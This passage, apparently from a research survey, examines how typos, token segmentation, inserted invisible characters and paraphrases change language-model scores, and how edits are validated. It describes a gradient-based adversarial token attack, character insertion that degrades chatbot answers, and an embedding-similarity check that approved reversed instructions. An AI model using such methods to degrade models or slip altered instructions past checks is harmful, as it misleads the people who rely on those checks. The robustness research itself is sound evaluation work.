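Rates are easier to compare if the random numbers are drawn once and reused. If the number drawn is 0.07 for "sees" and 0.18 for "day", the program damages only "sees" at p = 0.10. At p = 0.20, it damages "sees" in the same way and "day" as well. Each higher rate therefore includes all the edits made at the lower one. With new draws, the 20 percent variant might miss the words that mattered at 10 percent, and the model's score could rise by chance. Reusing the numbers matters most when testing a single prompt. Tao and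 colleagues found that a new seed changed their averages over more than 1,000 inputs by less than 0.3 percent.

### How a typing error changes the tokens

How badly a typing error breaks up a word depends on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, reports that those with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers with smaller units split a word in much the same way with or without the error.

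Dropping a word, by contrast, removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged. Tao and colleagues found that random character substitution changes the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word dropout at the same rate. They attribute this to the tokeniser, but part of the difference arises because one rate is per character and the other is per word. At a rate of 10 percent, character noise alters 41 percent of five-letter words, while word dropout removes 10 percent. The ratio would therefore be about four even if misspelling a word disturbed the tokens as much as removing it.

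Comparing models makes the tokeniser's role clearer. Tao and colleagues added noise to 1,000 sentences at rates up to 50 percent and measured how much each model's next-token probabilities changed. The 18 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, responded almost identically to word dropout. Their responses to character noise varied more than twice as much, and models that shared a tokeniser differed much less than models that did not. Results for typing errors in one model are therefore less likely to hold for other models than results for missing words.

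Zhu and colleagues tried to show that broken-up words cause wrong answers, rather than the longer prompts that come with them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the same 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 69.4 percent of the originals, 66.2 percent after they padded the prompts with neutral words, and 64.2 percent after keyboard errors that lengthened the prompts by the same amount. The two-point difference between padding and keyboard errors is weak evidence on 500 problems. Swaps broke up as many words as the keyboard errors, but the model still solved 68.2 percent, which contradicts the claim. In the study's main test, the same model at the same rate solved only 42.0 percent after swaps, so something other than the rate must differ between the two runs.

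Among 4,160 answers that had been right before the noise, an increase of one standard deviation in word fragmentation nearly doubled the odds that the answer became wrong. It nearly tripled them in a second calculation that also accounted for the added length. However, the data combined edit rates from 5 to 30 percent, and a higher rate both breaks up more words and destroys more information. Neither calculation included the edit rate, so they can't fully separate the effect of fragmentation from that of lost information.

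More direct evidence comes from intervening inside the model. A model first represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhu and colleagues replaced about three embeddings per prompt with those of similar tokens from the clean version, and accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems rose from 42 to 52 percent, compared with 80 percent without noise. Copying over only the clean prompt's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, made three of four models worse, because they then gave weight to the right positions while the tokens there were still damaged. Restoring both embeddings and attention recovered 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three of the four models.

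### Odd segmentation without misspelling

A typing error changes both the letters and the way the tokeniser divides them. Researchers can isolate the second effect by feeding the model an unusual sequence of tokens that spells the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With one token per character, Qwen 2.5 lost 8.5 percentage points on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 lost 16.0 and OLMo 2 lost 35.8.

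Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran the same test in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, then added noise by inserting one, two or three invisible Unicode characters after every visible one. The method is meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of them noise. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

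| Model | Normal prompt | One token per character | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | – | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Splitting words into single-character tokens alone lowered Qwen3-30B's score by less than three points, while inserting one character after each letter lowered it by more than fifty. For a model of this size, most of the drop came from the extra characters. Segmentation could still contribute to the harm from typing errors, because the tokens in this test spelled every word correctly, unlike those of a typo such as "pateints".

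The effect of inserted characters also depends on more than their rate. When Zhuo and colleagues randomly varied the number of insertions per character between zero and two, keeping the average at one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4 to 25.8 percent. Length had an even larger effect. They put uninformative background text before each problem, and without noise the longest version lowered accuracy by only one point. With one insertion per character throughout, accuracy fell to 5.2 percent. A rate that a model tolerates in a 20-word problem may therefore greatly reduce its accuracy on a long document.

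In one condition they inserted a visible "A" instead of an invisible character. Accuracy with one "A" after each character was 3.2 percent, lower than with two. They found that the tokeniser was merging many of the added letters with their neighbours into single tokens. When they forced it to keep every character separate, accuracy with one "A" was no longer lower than with two.

Models can handle such noise better when the prompt mentions it. With one insertion, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4 to 66.0 percent when the prompt included an instruction to remove the meaningless characters before answering, and a worked example raised it to 78.8 percent. A low score on noisy text may therefore partly reflect how the model approaches the prompt, as well as how much of the text it can recover.

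### How accuracy falls as errors accumulate

The simplest description of a response curve is exponential decay, in which each further increase in the rate removes the same proportion of what is left. Tao and colleagues fitted such curves to nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. If S(ε) is the score at edit rate ε, then

S(ε) / S(0) ≈ e^(−kε),

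where a larger k means a faster decline. For word dropout, k was between 1.41 and 1.57, so a model kept about 86 percent of its score at a rate of 10 percent. For character substitution, k was between 5.68 and 8.70, and a model kept between 42 and 57 percent.

Accuracy on questions need not follow such a curve. Zhu and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, and repeated the test with three seeds. The table shows average accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

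| Benchmark and noise | 0% of words | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, keyboard errors | 69 | 62 | 56 | 38 | 19 |
| GSM8K, swaps | 69 | 55 | 44 | 23 | 11 |
| GSM8K, added fillers ("um") | 69 | 69 | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| BoolQ, keyboard errors | 86 | 81 | 77 | 67 | 56 |
| BoolQ, swaps | 86 | 82 | 79 | 69 | 62 |

Errors reduce accuracy even at low rates. On GSM8K, swapping 5 percent of the words lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the decline slowed at higher rates. Keyboard errors did less harm at low rates but slightly more per word at higher rates.

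Zhu and colleagues conclude that BoolQ is comparatively robust and that mathematical reasoning suffers most. This holds for swaps, but for keyboard errors it depends on whether scores are measured against guessing, which gets half of the BoolQ questions right and almost none of the GSM8K questions. At a rate of 30 percent, keyboard errors removed 29 of the 36 points by which the models had beaten guessing on BoolQ (about 80 percent) and 50 of the 69 points on GSM8K (about 72 percent). A benchmark with few answer options will look robust at high rates because its scores can't fall much below what guessing would get.

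Larger models' scores fall less, but they still fall. At a noise rate of 10 percent, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode switched off fell from an average of 90.8 percent on the four benchmarks to 81.5 after keyboard errors and 85.8 after swaps. With extended reasoning, it started at 90.5 percent and fell further, to 75.8 and 81.8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning spreads the early misreading instead of correcting it. The finding needs a larger test, because they used only 100 items per benchmark and, on one of the four, PIQA, reasoning halved the loss from keyboard errors.

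### Six kinds of noise and two measures

Chan and colleagues compared six kinds of edit at the same three nominal rates, using 300 passages of Wikipedia text, four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen 2.5 models. The test had no questions to answer, so they used two other measures.

Output divergence compares a model's outputs from the noisy and clean passages. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one output into the other, divided by the length of the longer, so 0 means the outputs are identical. Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a text is under a model. It reverses the sign of the average log-probability per token that Jiang and colleagues used to rank words. The smallest GPT-2, whose results are in the table, scored 3.92 on clean text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 percent per token.

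| Kind of edit | Divergence at 5% | 30% | 50% | Neg. log-likelihood at 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard errors | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
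| Shuffling in a window | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Which edit appears most harmful depends on which of the two measures is used. At a 50 percent noise rate, random characters changed the generated text the most but ranked fifth of six on negative log-likelihood. Random tokens ranked first on that measure, even though they changed the generated text only about as much as random words did.

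Negative log-likelihood also fell for both kinds of character noise between 30 and 50 percent, even though the text was no easier to follow and output divergence kept rising. This is probably because few words remained whole by then, so the tokeniser cut the passage into very short pieces, many of them single characters. Each piece is easier to guess because there are far fewer characters than words. Random tokens have the opposite effect if the measure covers the edited passage itself. Every replaced token is close to unpredictable, so the score rises even if the model can still follow the rest.

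Comparisons between rows also need care because the rates refer to different units. Altering 5 percent of characters changed the output nearly as much as replacing 30 percent of words (0.54 and 0.57), but altering 5 percent of characters can damage more than a fifth of all five-letter words.

All these edits are random. To see how much worse a chosen edit can be, Chan and colleagues adapted HotFlip's gradient method. They picked positions at random, used the gradient to list 50 promising replacement tokens for each, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the negative log-likelihood the most. As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions, so only the choice of token differed.

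At 5 percent, the chosen tokens raised the smallest GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 5.38, compared with 4.81 for random tokens. At 30 percent, the figures were 11.03 and 8.52. Part of this gap arises because the attack used negative log-likelihood to select the tokens. The attack did not target output divergence, but this was also higher with chosen tokens than with random ones (0.25 versus 0.18 at 5 percent, and 0.64 versus 0.57 at 30 percent). All six models showed the same pattern on both measures.

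These numbers don't represent current models, because the largest of the six models has only about 1.5 billion parameters and sensitivity to noise depends heavily on size. When Zhuo and colleagues split text into one token per character, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent on GSM8K, while Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent. Chan and colleagues' warning about measures and the design of their control still apply.

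### Where the errors land

Two variants with the same edit rate can affect a model's accuracy very differently. Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 10 percent of the words in GSM8K problems and examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the original problem. The answer changed from right to wrong in 77 percent of cases when a swap hit a number and in 33 percent when it did not. Once they accounted for whether a swap hit a number, the share of damaged tokens no longer predicted failure.

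They explain that a number usually appears once and that nothing else in the problem reveals it. This also means that many of these flips aren't mistakes. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that solves the problem correctly with 84 gets a different answer. Zhu and colleagues describe their noise as meaning-preserving but also note that a corrupted number is still a valid number, which no program could restore. Some of the apparent accuracy loss on GSM8K therefore comes from changed problems. This may be why swaps hurt GPT-5.4 there much more than keyboard errors did (15 points versus 4 without reasoning), although swaps did less harm on the other three benchmarks.

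A further experiment controlled the location of the noise. It used maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and placed swaps either in the relevant text or in an irrelevant stretch of equal length. Swaps in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, and those in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The amount of noise was equal, so the difference is due to location, though some of the 21 points may again come from altered numbers.

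In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which part of a longer prompt is most sensitive to edits. They divided prompts into the role ("You are a medical expert"), the directive (the main instruction or question), additional information, the output format and the examples. They edited one part at a time, for instance by inserting symbols such as "@" and "#" into its words. They gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on tasks covering medical questions, Latin translation, password strength and programming.

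With inserted symbols, the models failed in 60.4 percent of cases when the noise was in the directive, 54.8 percent when it was in the additional information and 52.2 percent when it was in the role. In the control group, where the edits touched none of the meaningful parts, the models failed in 54.2 percent of cases. Compared with this control, noise in the directive raised the failure rate by about six points, and noise in the role, the output format or the examples did no measurable harm.

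Even those six points may not reflect the importance of instructions. Zheng and colleagues count the question's data as part of the directive. In the password task, the model has to work out how many changes a password needs to become strong. The directive contains that password, so inserting a "#" in it can change the correct answer. The parts also differ in length. In the same prompt, the role is one sentence and the directive is three, so an equal error rate would put more errors in the directive. To measure the effect of location, a researcher would have to put the same number of errors in each part and leave the data unchanged.

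## How are paraphrases made to differ in known ways?

Researchers can set the rate at which a program adds typing errors. Paraphrasing has no such setting, and most researchers use a language model to do it. The simplest instruction is some version of "rewrite this", which might turn the clinic problem into "Suppose a clinic employs three nurses, each of whom attends to eight patients daily. What is the total number of patients treated over a five-day period?" The answer is still 120, but the rewrite has changed most of the words, merged two sentences, spelled out the digits, added six words and made the tone more formal. If a model gives a different answer, any of these changes could be the cause.

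*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) had a model paraphrase tens of thousands of benchmark questions five times each. The model was instructed to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, which left vocabulary, syntax, length and tone free to vary. Such paraphrases may be enough to show whether scores depend on wording, but not which aspect of the wording matters.

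### Narrowing the instruction

One way to control how a paraphrase differs from the original is to list what must stay the same. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses an instruction that specifies which sentences to rewrite and requires the model to keep their facts, numbers, tone and approximate length. This controls which sentences change, but their wording and syntax still change together.

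A stricter instruction names a single linguistic operation, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, changing the word order or making the register more formal. Models don't reliably follow such instructions. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), a model was told to lower or raise particular linguistic features of a prompt. It successfully lowered 46.2 percent of the measured features and raised 61.5 percent, but could do both for only 30.8 percent.

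Researchers measure the paraphrases and reject any that fail a check. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), ChatGPT wrote paraphrases with a different sentence structure, and the researchers kept only those whose word overlap with the original was below 0.65. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses two checks. The embeddings of the original and the paraphrase must be similar enough to suggest that the meaning is preserved, and the word overlap between paraphrases must be low enough to show that their wording differs.

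Researchers can also fix how much of the text a paraphrase changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases as control edits, so each had to change the same share of tokens as the edit it was compared with. They calculated this share by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements between the original and the paraphrase, then dividing by the original's length. They gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target share, and reported the measured share to it after each attempt.

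| Target share of tokens | Paraphrases needed | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 157 | 97.5% |
| 5–20% | 47 | 100% |
| Above 20% | 196 | 21.9% |

For a 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the model immediately met a one-token target by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Another target for the same message was 222 token operations, nearly four times the message's length, because the edit to be matched was a long, colourful rewrite. The best paraphrase after 50 attempts had 142 operations. When no attempt was close enough, Yang and colleagues used the nearest one below the target, so paraphrases that missed the target always changed too little text.

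Translating a prompt into another language and back produces a paraphrase without any instruction to rewrite. Translating the clinic problem into German and back, for example, may change "are seen" to "are treated" and "per day" to "a day". However, the researcher can't set the size of the change, and a mistranslation can alter the problem. The result also depends on the language and the translation system, so both belong in the report.

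### From 26 operations to five

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) had already tested one linguistic operation at a time in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*. They used an existing list of 26 operations in six families, including vocabulary, syntax and morphology (for instance "must" for "should"). They trained GPT-3.5 to apply these operations to the instructions of 120 tasks, then gave the paraphrased instructions to five open models with 7 to 104 billion parameters.

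Changes in vocabulary brought the largest median gain, at 1.26 percent, followed by changes in syntax at 1.19 percent. Some individual effects were much larger, in both directions. On summarisation, changes in morphology raised the score of Command R+, the largest of the five models, by 23.6 percent and lowered that of Llama 3 8B by 16.4 percent.

Wahle and colleagues also calculate that Llama 3 8B could gain 21.1 percent if the best prompt were always picked for it. This figure overstates the gain, because the best of 27 versions will usually beat the original by chance alone. Only a test on fresh examples would show how much of the gain is real. They also acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes confused one operation with another, so some paraphrases may be mislabeled.

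In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a framework called AUGMENT, which checks every paraphrase before using it. They chose five types of paraphrase that reflect how people write, including features of African American English (AAE). GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five paraphrases per sentence and type, in order of preference. The instructions included an example and explicit limits, such as not replacing any other words when changing prepositions.

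A paraphrase has to pass three checks. Its embedding must have a similarity above 0.75 to the original's. It must also sound natural, as measured by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a model. For most types of paraphrase, the perplexity may be at most 2.5 times the original's. The third check is specific to the type, such as a program that detects passive sentences. If no candidate passes, the original sentence stays in place.

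Human annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases by the same three criteria. In the table, "valid" is the share they accepted before filtering, and "filter precision" is the share of paraphrases that passed the automatic filter that the annotators also accepted.

| Type | Example | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Filter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "Results of" → "Results for" | 82.2% | 65.0% | 88.7% |
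| Synonyms | "bought" → "acquired" | 76.7% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Voice | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 33.4% | 38.5% | 42.6% |
| Formal style | "I got" → "I have received" | 92.1% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| AAE | "They are walking" → "They walking" | 71.9% | 75.8% | 82.7% |

The models did worst at changing the voice, though it sounds like the most mechanical of the five changes. They often rearranged a sentence without changing its voice, or added synonyms. The filter barely helped: after filtering, 42.6 percent of the paraphrases were valid, only a little more than before. For synonyms, it didn't help at all. The annotators often disagreed about synonyms too, mostly over whether a sentence sounded natural, so part of the problem is that nobody has a precise definition of a good paraphrase.

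### What an average hides

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight subjects from MMLU and all of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A BBQ item describes two people, asks a question about them and offers three answers, one of which is that the text doesn't give enough information. For comparison, the same two rewriters also produced uncontrolled paraphrases when asked only to paraphrase the sentence.

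Averaged over all paraphrase types, accuracy changed little. No model's accuracy changed by more than 1.76 percent of its original value on BBQ or 3.81 percent on MMLU, and controlled and uncontrolled paraphrases gave similar results. Some types had opposite effects that cancelled out in the average. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by 0.12 percent overall, but it rose by 1.92 percent with formal style and fell by 1.6 percent with synonyms.

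The gaps were wider within single categories. For Gemma 3 12B, the most accurate of the nine models, voice changes lowered accuracy by 7.34 percent on items about disability and raised it by 3.1 percent on items about sexual orientation. With uncontrolled paraphrases, the changes were −3.49 and +0.22 percent. In one disability item, two people come into a lawyer's office, one in a wheelchair, and the question is who couldn't follow the discussion. The model correctly answered that it couldn't tell. When the context was reworded so that the office "was entered by two people", it chose the man in the wheelchair.

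These are relative changes. Starting from Gemma's overall BBQ accuracy of 82.45 percent, a fall of 7.34 percent would be about six percentage points.

It is less certain that the passive voice caused them. More than half of the voice changes that the filter accepted failed the annotators' criteria, and some items kept their original wording because no paraphrase passed the filter. The "voice" condition therefore mixes real voice changes with other rewordings and unedited text. Each type's result also averages two paraphrases per item, while the uncontrolled result averages ten. Averaging more paraphrases reduces chance variation, so the uncontrolled figures would probably vary less even if type made no difference.

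Chance is a bigger concern on MMLU. Formal style lowered Gemma's accuracy on the Global Facts questions by 4.44 percent, while uncontrolled paraphrases raised it by 2.44 percent, which Chataigner and colleagues present as a hidden reversal. The standard test set has only 100 questions on that subject, so if the model gets about half of them right, 4.44 percent is two questions. Across all eight subjects, none of the five types changed Gemma's accuracy significantly. All five did on BBQ, so the evidence that effects depend on the type of paraphrase comes mainly from BBQ.

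### Rewriting in five directions at once

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, worked on a much larger scale with much looser edits. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and maths, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two variants of each with five strategies:

- restructuring the sentences and replacing words
- surrounding the task with irrelevant background
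- switching to a very different style, such as that of a legal contract
- adding vague or conditional phrases such as "roughly" and "if applicable"
- adding typos, stray capitals and irregular spacing

Each instruction has 11 prompts, including the original, for a total of 132,000. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100, giving the most weight to accuracy and relevance.

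For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its 11 scores. Instructions with higher means had less spread:

mean ≈ 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation, with R² = 0.70.

Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts which perform well are inherently more robust. Arithmetic explains part of the link between high scores and low spread. Suppose ten answers score 90 and one variant's answer fails with a score of 20. The failure lowers the mean from 90 to about 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 20, whatever its cause. A scale that stops at 100 also leaves little room for spread near the top. A better test would predict the spread from something measured separately, such as the scores on a different set of variants.

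The edits also change more than wording. The rewriting instruction required every variant to differ from the original in at least two aspects, such as structure, tone or length, so a single strategy bundles several changes. Adding "roughly" to a request can change what counts as a good answer, yet the scoring model compared all 11 answers with the original instruction. A model could therefore lose points for answering the vaguer request as written.

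### Putting paraphrases in order of size

Researchers who can't control exactly what a paraphrase changes can still measure how much it differs from the original. Here are three graded paraphrases of the clinic problem and a fourth that doesn't fit the grading. Word edits are the number of insertions, deletions and replacements, divided by the baseline prompt's 20 words. Vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

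| Paraphrase | Word edits | Vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Small: "A clinic has 3 nurses. Each nurse sees 8 patients a day. How many patients are seen in 5 days?" | 5% | 0.95 |
| Medium: "A clinic employs 3 nurses. Every nurse treats 8 people per day. How many people are treated in 5 days?" | 30% | 0.58 |
| Large: "3 nurses work in a clinic, treating 8 people daily apiece. What number of people do they treat over 5 days?" | 95% | 0.26 |
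| Reordered: "How many patients are seen in 5 days if a clinic has 3 nurses and each nurse sees 8 patients per day?" | 90% | 0.90 |

The reordered version is almost as far from the original as the large paraphrase when measured by word edits, but its vocabulary distance is close to that of the small paraphrase. The measures differ because edit distance counts a moved phrase as a deletion and an insertion, while vocabulary overlap ignores word order.

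Embedding distance ranks the variants in yet another order. In the data of Xie and colleagues, the vague variants were nearest to the originals, at about 0.07, and those with typos and messy spacing were farthest away, at about 0.36. A person would probably rank them the other way, because typos don't change the request and a vague word like "roughly" may. Paraphrases can also be close in meaning while sharing few words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Claude 3 Opus to reword instructions for models that grade other models' answers. The versions had a vocabulary overlap of only 0.38 but high semantic similarity, and people who rated whether two versions asked for the same evaluation gave them an average of 76 out of 100.

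None of these measures can establish that two texts have the same meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the paraphrases "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" changes only one word but reverses the advice.

The choice of measure can decide the result of an experiment. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, sort the paraphrases of a programming task by their distance from the original and test the nearest first. They stop when the model writes a program that behaves differently from its program for the original wording. If d(x, t) is the distance between paraphrase x and original t, the quantity they want is

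Δ(t) = the smallest d(x, t) at which the model fails.

One method records the distance at which the model fails and the distance of its last success before that, because text changes in steps and there may be no wording to test between the two. Averaging both distances over many tasks gives the model's robustness.

Suppose a model solves every version of the clinic problem in the table except the reordered one. If we sort the versions by word edits, the model passes at 5 and 30 percent and fails at 90, so it looks robust. If we sort them by vocabulary overlap, the reordered version comes second, and the model fails at a distance of 0.10 (one minus the overlap). The test stops there, before the medium and large paraphrases, which the model would have passed.

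Paul and colleagues list eight measures and note that the result depends on which one is used. They also show that counting replaced words isn't enough. Their replacements are words that occur in similar contexts, and in a task about replacing a character in a text, this can produce "an applicable character" or "a specified protagonist while another character". Only the first is still recognisable as the same task. They deliberately keep such bad word choices because real users make them too, but a failure on the second variant reflects the poor wording more than a weakness in the model.

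Paraphrases that change more of the prompt don't necessarily lower scores. Wahle and colleagues measured changes in length, word position and vocabulary, and found that their correlations with task performance were close to zero. Large rewordings can still make scores much less stable without changing the average, if they help on some tasks and hurt on others.

### When the rewriting model improves the prompt

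Language models tend to write clear, correct prose, so a model asked to paraphrase a prompt may also tidy it. In the first rewrite of the clinic problem, the question became "What is the total number of patients treated". The word "total" makes it harder to overlook the number of nurses and answer 40. A model that answered 40 before the rewrite and 120 after it would seem sensitive to wording, even though the rewrite had made the problem easier.

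Some paraphrases change more than the wording. One instruction in the work of Wahle and colleagues was to determine how people feel about a text, and its paraphrase told the model to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. They credit the gain to more specific vocabulary, but the paraphrase also supplied the list of permitted answers, which the original lacked. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the rewriter was instructed to tidy the text by completing any sentence fragment "in a natural way".

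Xie and colleagues built a rewriter to improve prompts by adding technical terms and explicit directions. Average scores rose on four of the six kinds of task, including coding (from 77.2 to 83.2) and logic puzzles (from 73.5 to 80.3), and fell on creative writing and health questions. The standard deviation on coding fell by 40 percent. In one example, the rewriter turned a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for one that uses QuickSort, a specific sorting method. This is a reasonable way to get better code, but it fails as a paraphrase because it makes a decision that the original prompt left to the model.

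Filters can add to the bias. A perplexity limit removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and in AUGMENT it wrongly rejected many valid paraphrases in African American English. Chataigner and colleagues suspect that the model used to calculate perplexity was biased against the dialect. Such a filter leaves text that is closer to standard edited English than the writing of the users the test is supposed to represent.

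A second rewriting model can reveal patterns peculiar to the first model's paraphrases. Both models need the same instruction, and their paraphrases must change about the same amount of text. In AUGMENT, the paraphrases into African American English changed 5.4 percent of the text on average when GPT-4o wrote them and 21.9 percent when DeepSeek did, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of the rewriter with the effect of the edit's size. Chataigner and colleagues had the data for a matched comparison, but their main results pool the paraphrases from both rewriters. They excluded both rewriters from the models under test, so no model was tested on its own paraphrases.

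Some paraphrases should come from people, because two models may still both tidy the text they rewrite. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 70 percent of a set of problems in their original wording, 75 percent after either of two models has rewritten them, and 68 percent after people have. The gain would then probably come from tidying that both rewriters do. With only the first rewriter's text, the 75 percent would look like evidence that the original wording had lowered the model's score. People also tidy when asked to paraphrase, so their instructions should tell them to leave typos, fragments and ambiguities alone. Having a model rewrite its own paraphrase can also help reveal a habit of tidying, which should show up again in the second version.

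## How can one check that an edit changed only what it was meant to change?

Rewriting models tidy text even without being instructed to, and a program that swaps one word can damage a question. Researchers therefore have to decide what each edit should leave unchanged, then check that it did.

### Same answer or same message

Suppose the clinic problem becomes "A prison has 3 guards. Each guard searches 8 prisoners per day. How many prisoners do they search in 5 days?" The correct answer is still 120, so the edit passes if only the answer has to stay the same. It fails if the whole message has to stay the same, because the text is now about searches in a prison.

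Milder edits can also preserve the correct answer but change what the message conveys. If the clinic problem opens with "I'm really worried about getting this wrong", the answer is still 120, but a good reply might begin by reassuring the writer.

The answer standard is enough to tell whether a model made a mistake, but not why. If a model solves the clinic problem but fails the prison one, the change of topic could be responsible. Some requests, such as those for medical advice, have no single right answer, so the researcher has to compare the messages.

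### Asking people

People can apply either standard, but their judgments depend on what they are asked. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, annotators rated whether two versions of a grading instruction required the same evaluation task. Those in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) decided whether two versions of a question "ask the exact same thing". Romanou and colleagues asked whether an edit had changed or removed information needed to reach the same answer. The prison problem passes Romanou and colleagues' test but would probably fail the "exact same thing" test.

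Raw agreement between annotators means little when nearly every pair is fine. If two annotators each mark 98 percent of pairs as "same", they will agree on 96 percent even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

so an observed agreement of 97 percent would give a kappa of only 0.23. The annotators in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reached 0.78, which is good evidence that they understood the question in the same way.

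For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, five annotators split 1,072 pairs between them, and their verdicts matched those of an automatic check on 96.9 to 98.0 percent of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The paper points out that this is agreement with the check, not agreement between annotators. The annotators judged versions that the check had kept, so the figures don't show how many good versions it threw away.

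Annotators who see one good pair after another may start approving everything. When Romanou and colleagues had people rate paraphrases from 1 to 5, about 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. They had mixed in deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5 percent of the items, to check that the annotators still used the lower end of the scale.

### Asking a language model

Having people judge every pair is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge them all and ask people to check a sample. Researchers then have to choose how strict the model should be. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested a small Qwen model as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. It set the cutoff at 4, the rating for very similar sentences with minor differences. Changing "5 days" to "6 days" in the clinic problem might count as a minor difference, yet it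 changes the answer.

A language model used as a judge can also share the weaknesses of the models under test. It also receives the edited text as tokens, so a misspelling that causes errors in those models may cause errors in the judge. If the judge then labels the meaning as changed, the researcher can't tell whether the edit changed the meaning or only made the text hard for a language model to process.

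### Why similarity scores miss reversals

Embedding similarity, one of AUGMENT's filters for paraphrases, takes little compute. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a check of this type from a working AI system, where it was supposed to detect rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed.

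The check flagged a rewrite only if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped, because these 56 rewrites scored between 0.83 and 0.9997, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

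The cause is the mismatch between wording and meaning in Wahle's examples about procrastination. In Frias's texts, vocabulary overlap with the original was about 0.72 for the typical reversal and 0.06 for the typical full restatement. Cosine similarity follows wording closely, so it tends to be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 texts. Two kept the meaning and two broke it, and each pair had one variant with close wording and one with distant wording. Frias measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen faithful variant scored higher than a randomly chosen one that broke the meaning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Frias compared only closely worded reversals with distantly worded restatements, this chance was zero in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every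 faithful restatement.

When wording was balanced, the figure ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, depending on the embedding model and the task. Some embeddings therefore reflect a reversal, but the best cutoff depended on how much wording the two texts shared. The study used only ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and wording, and only one annotator.

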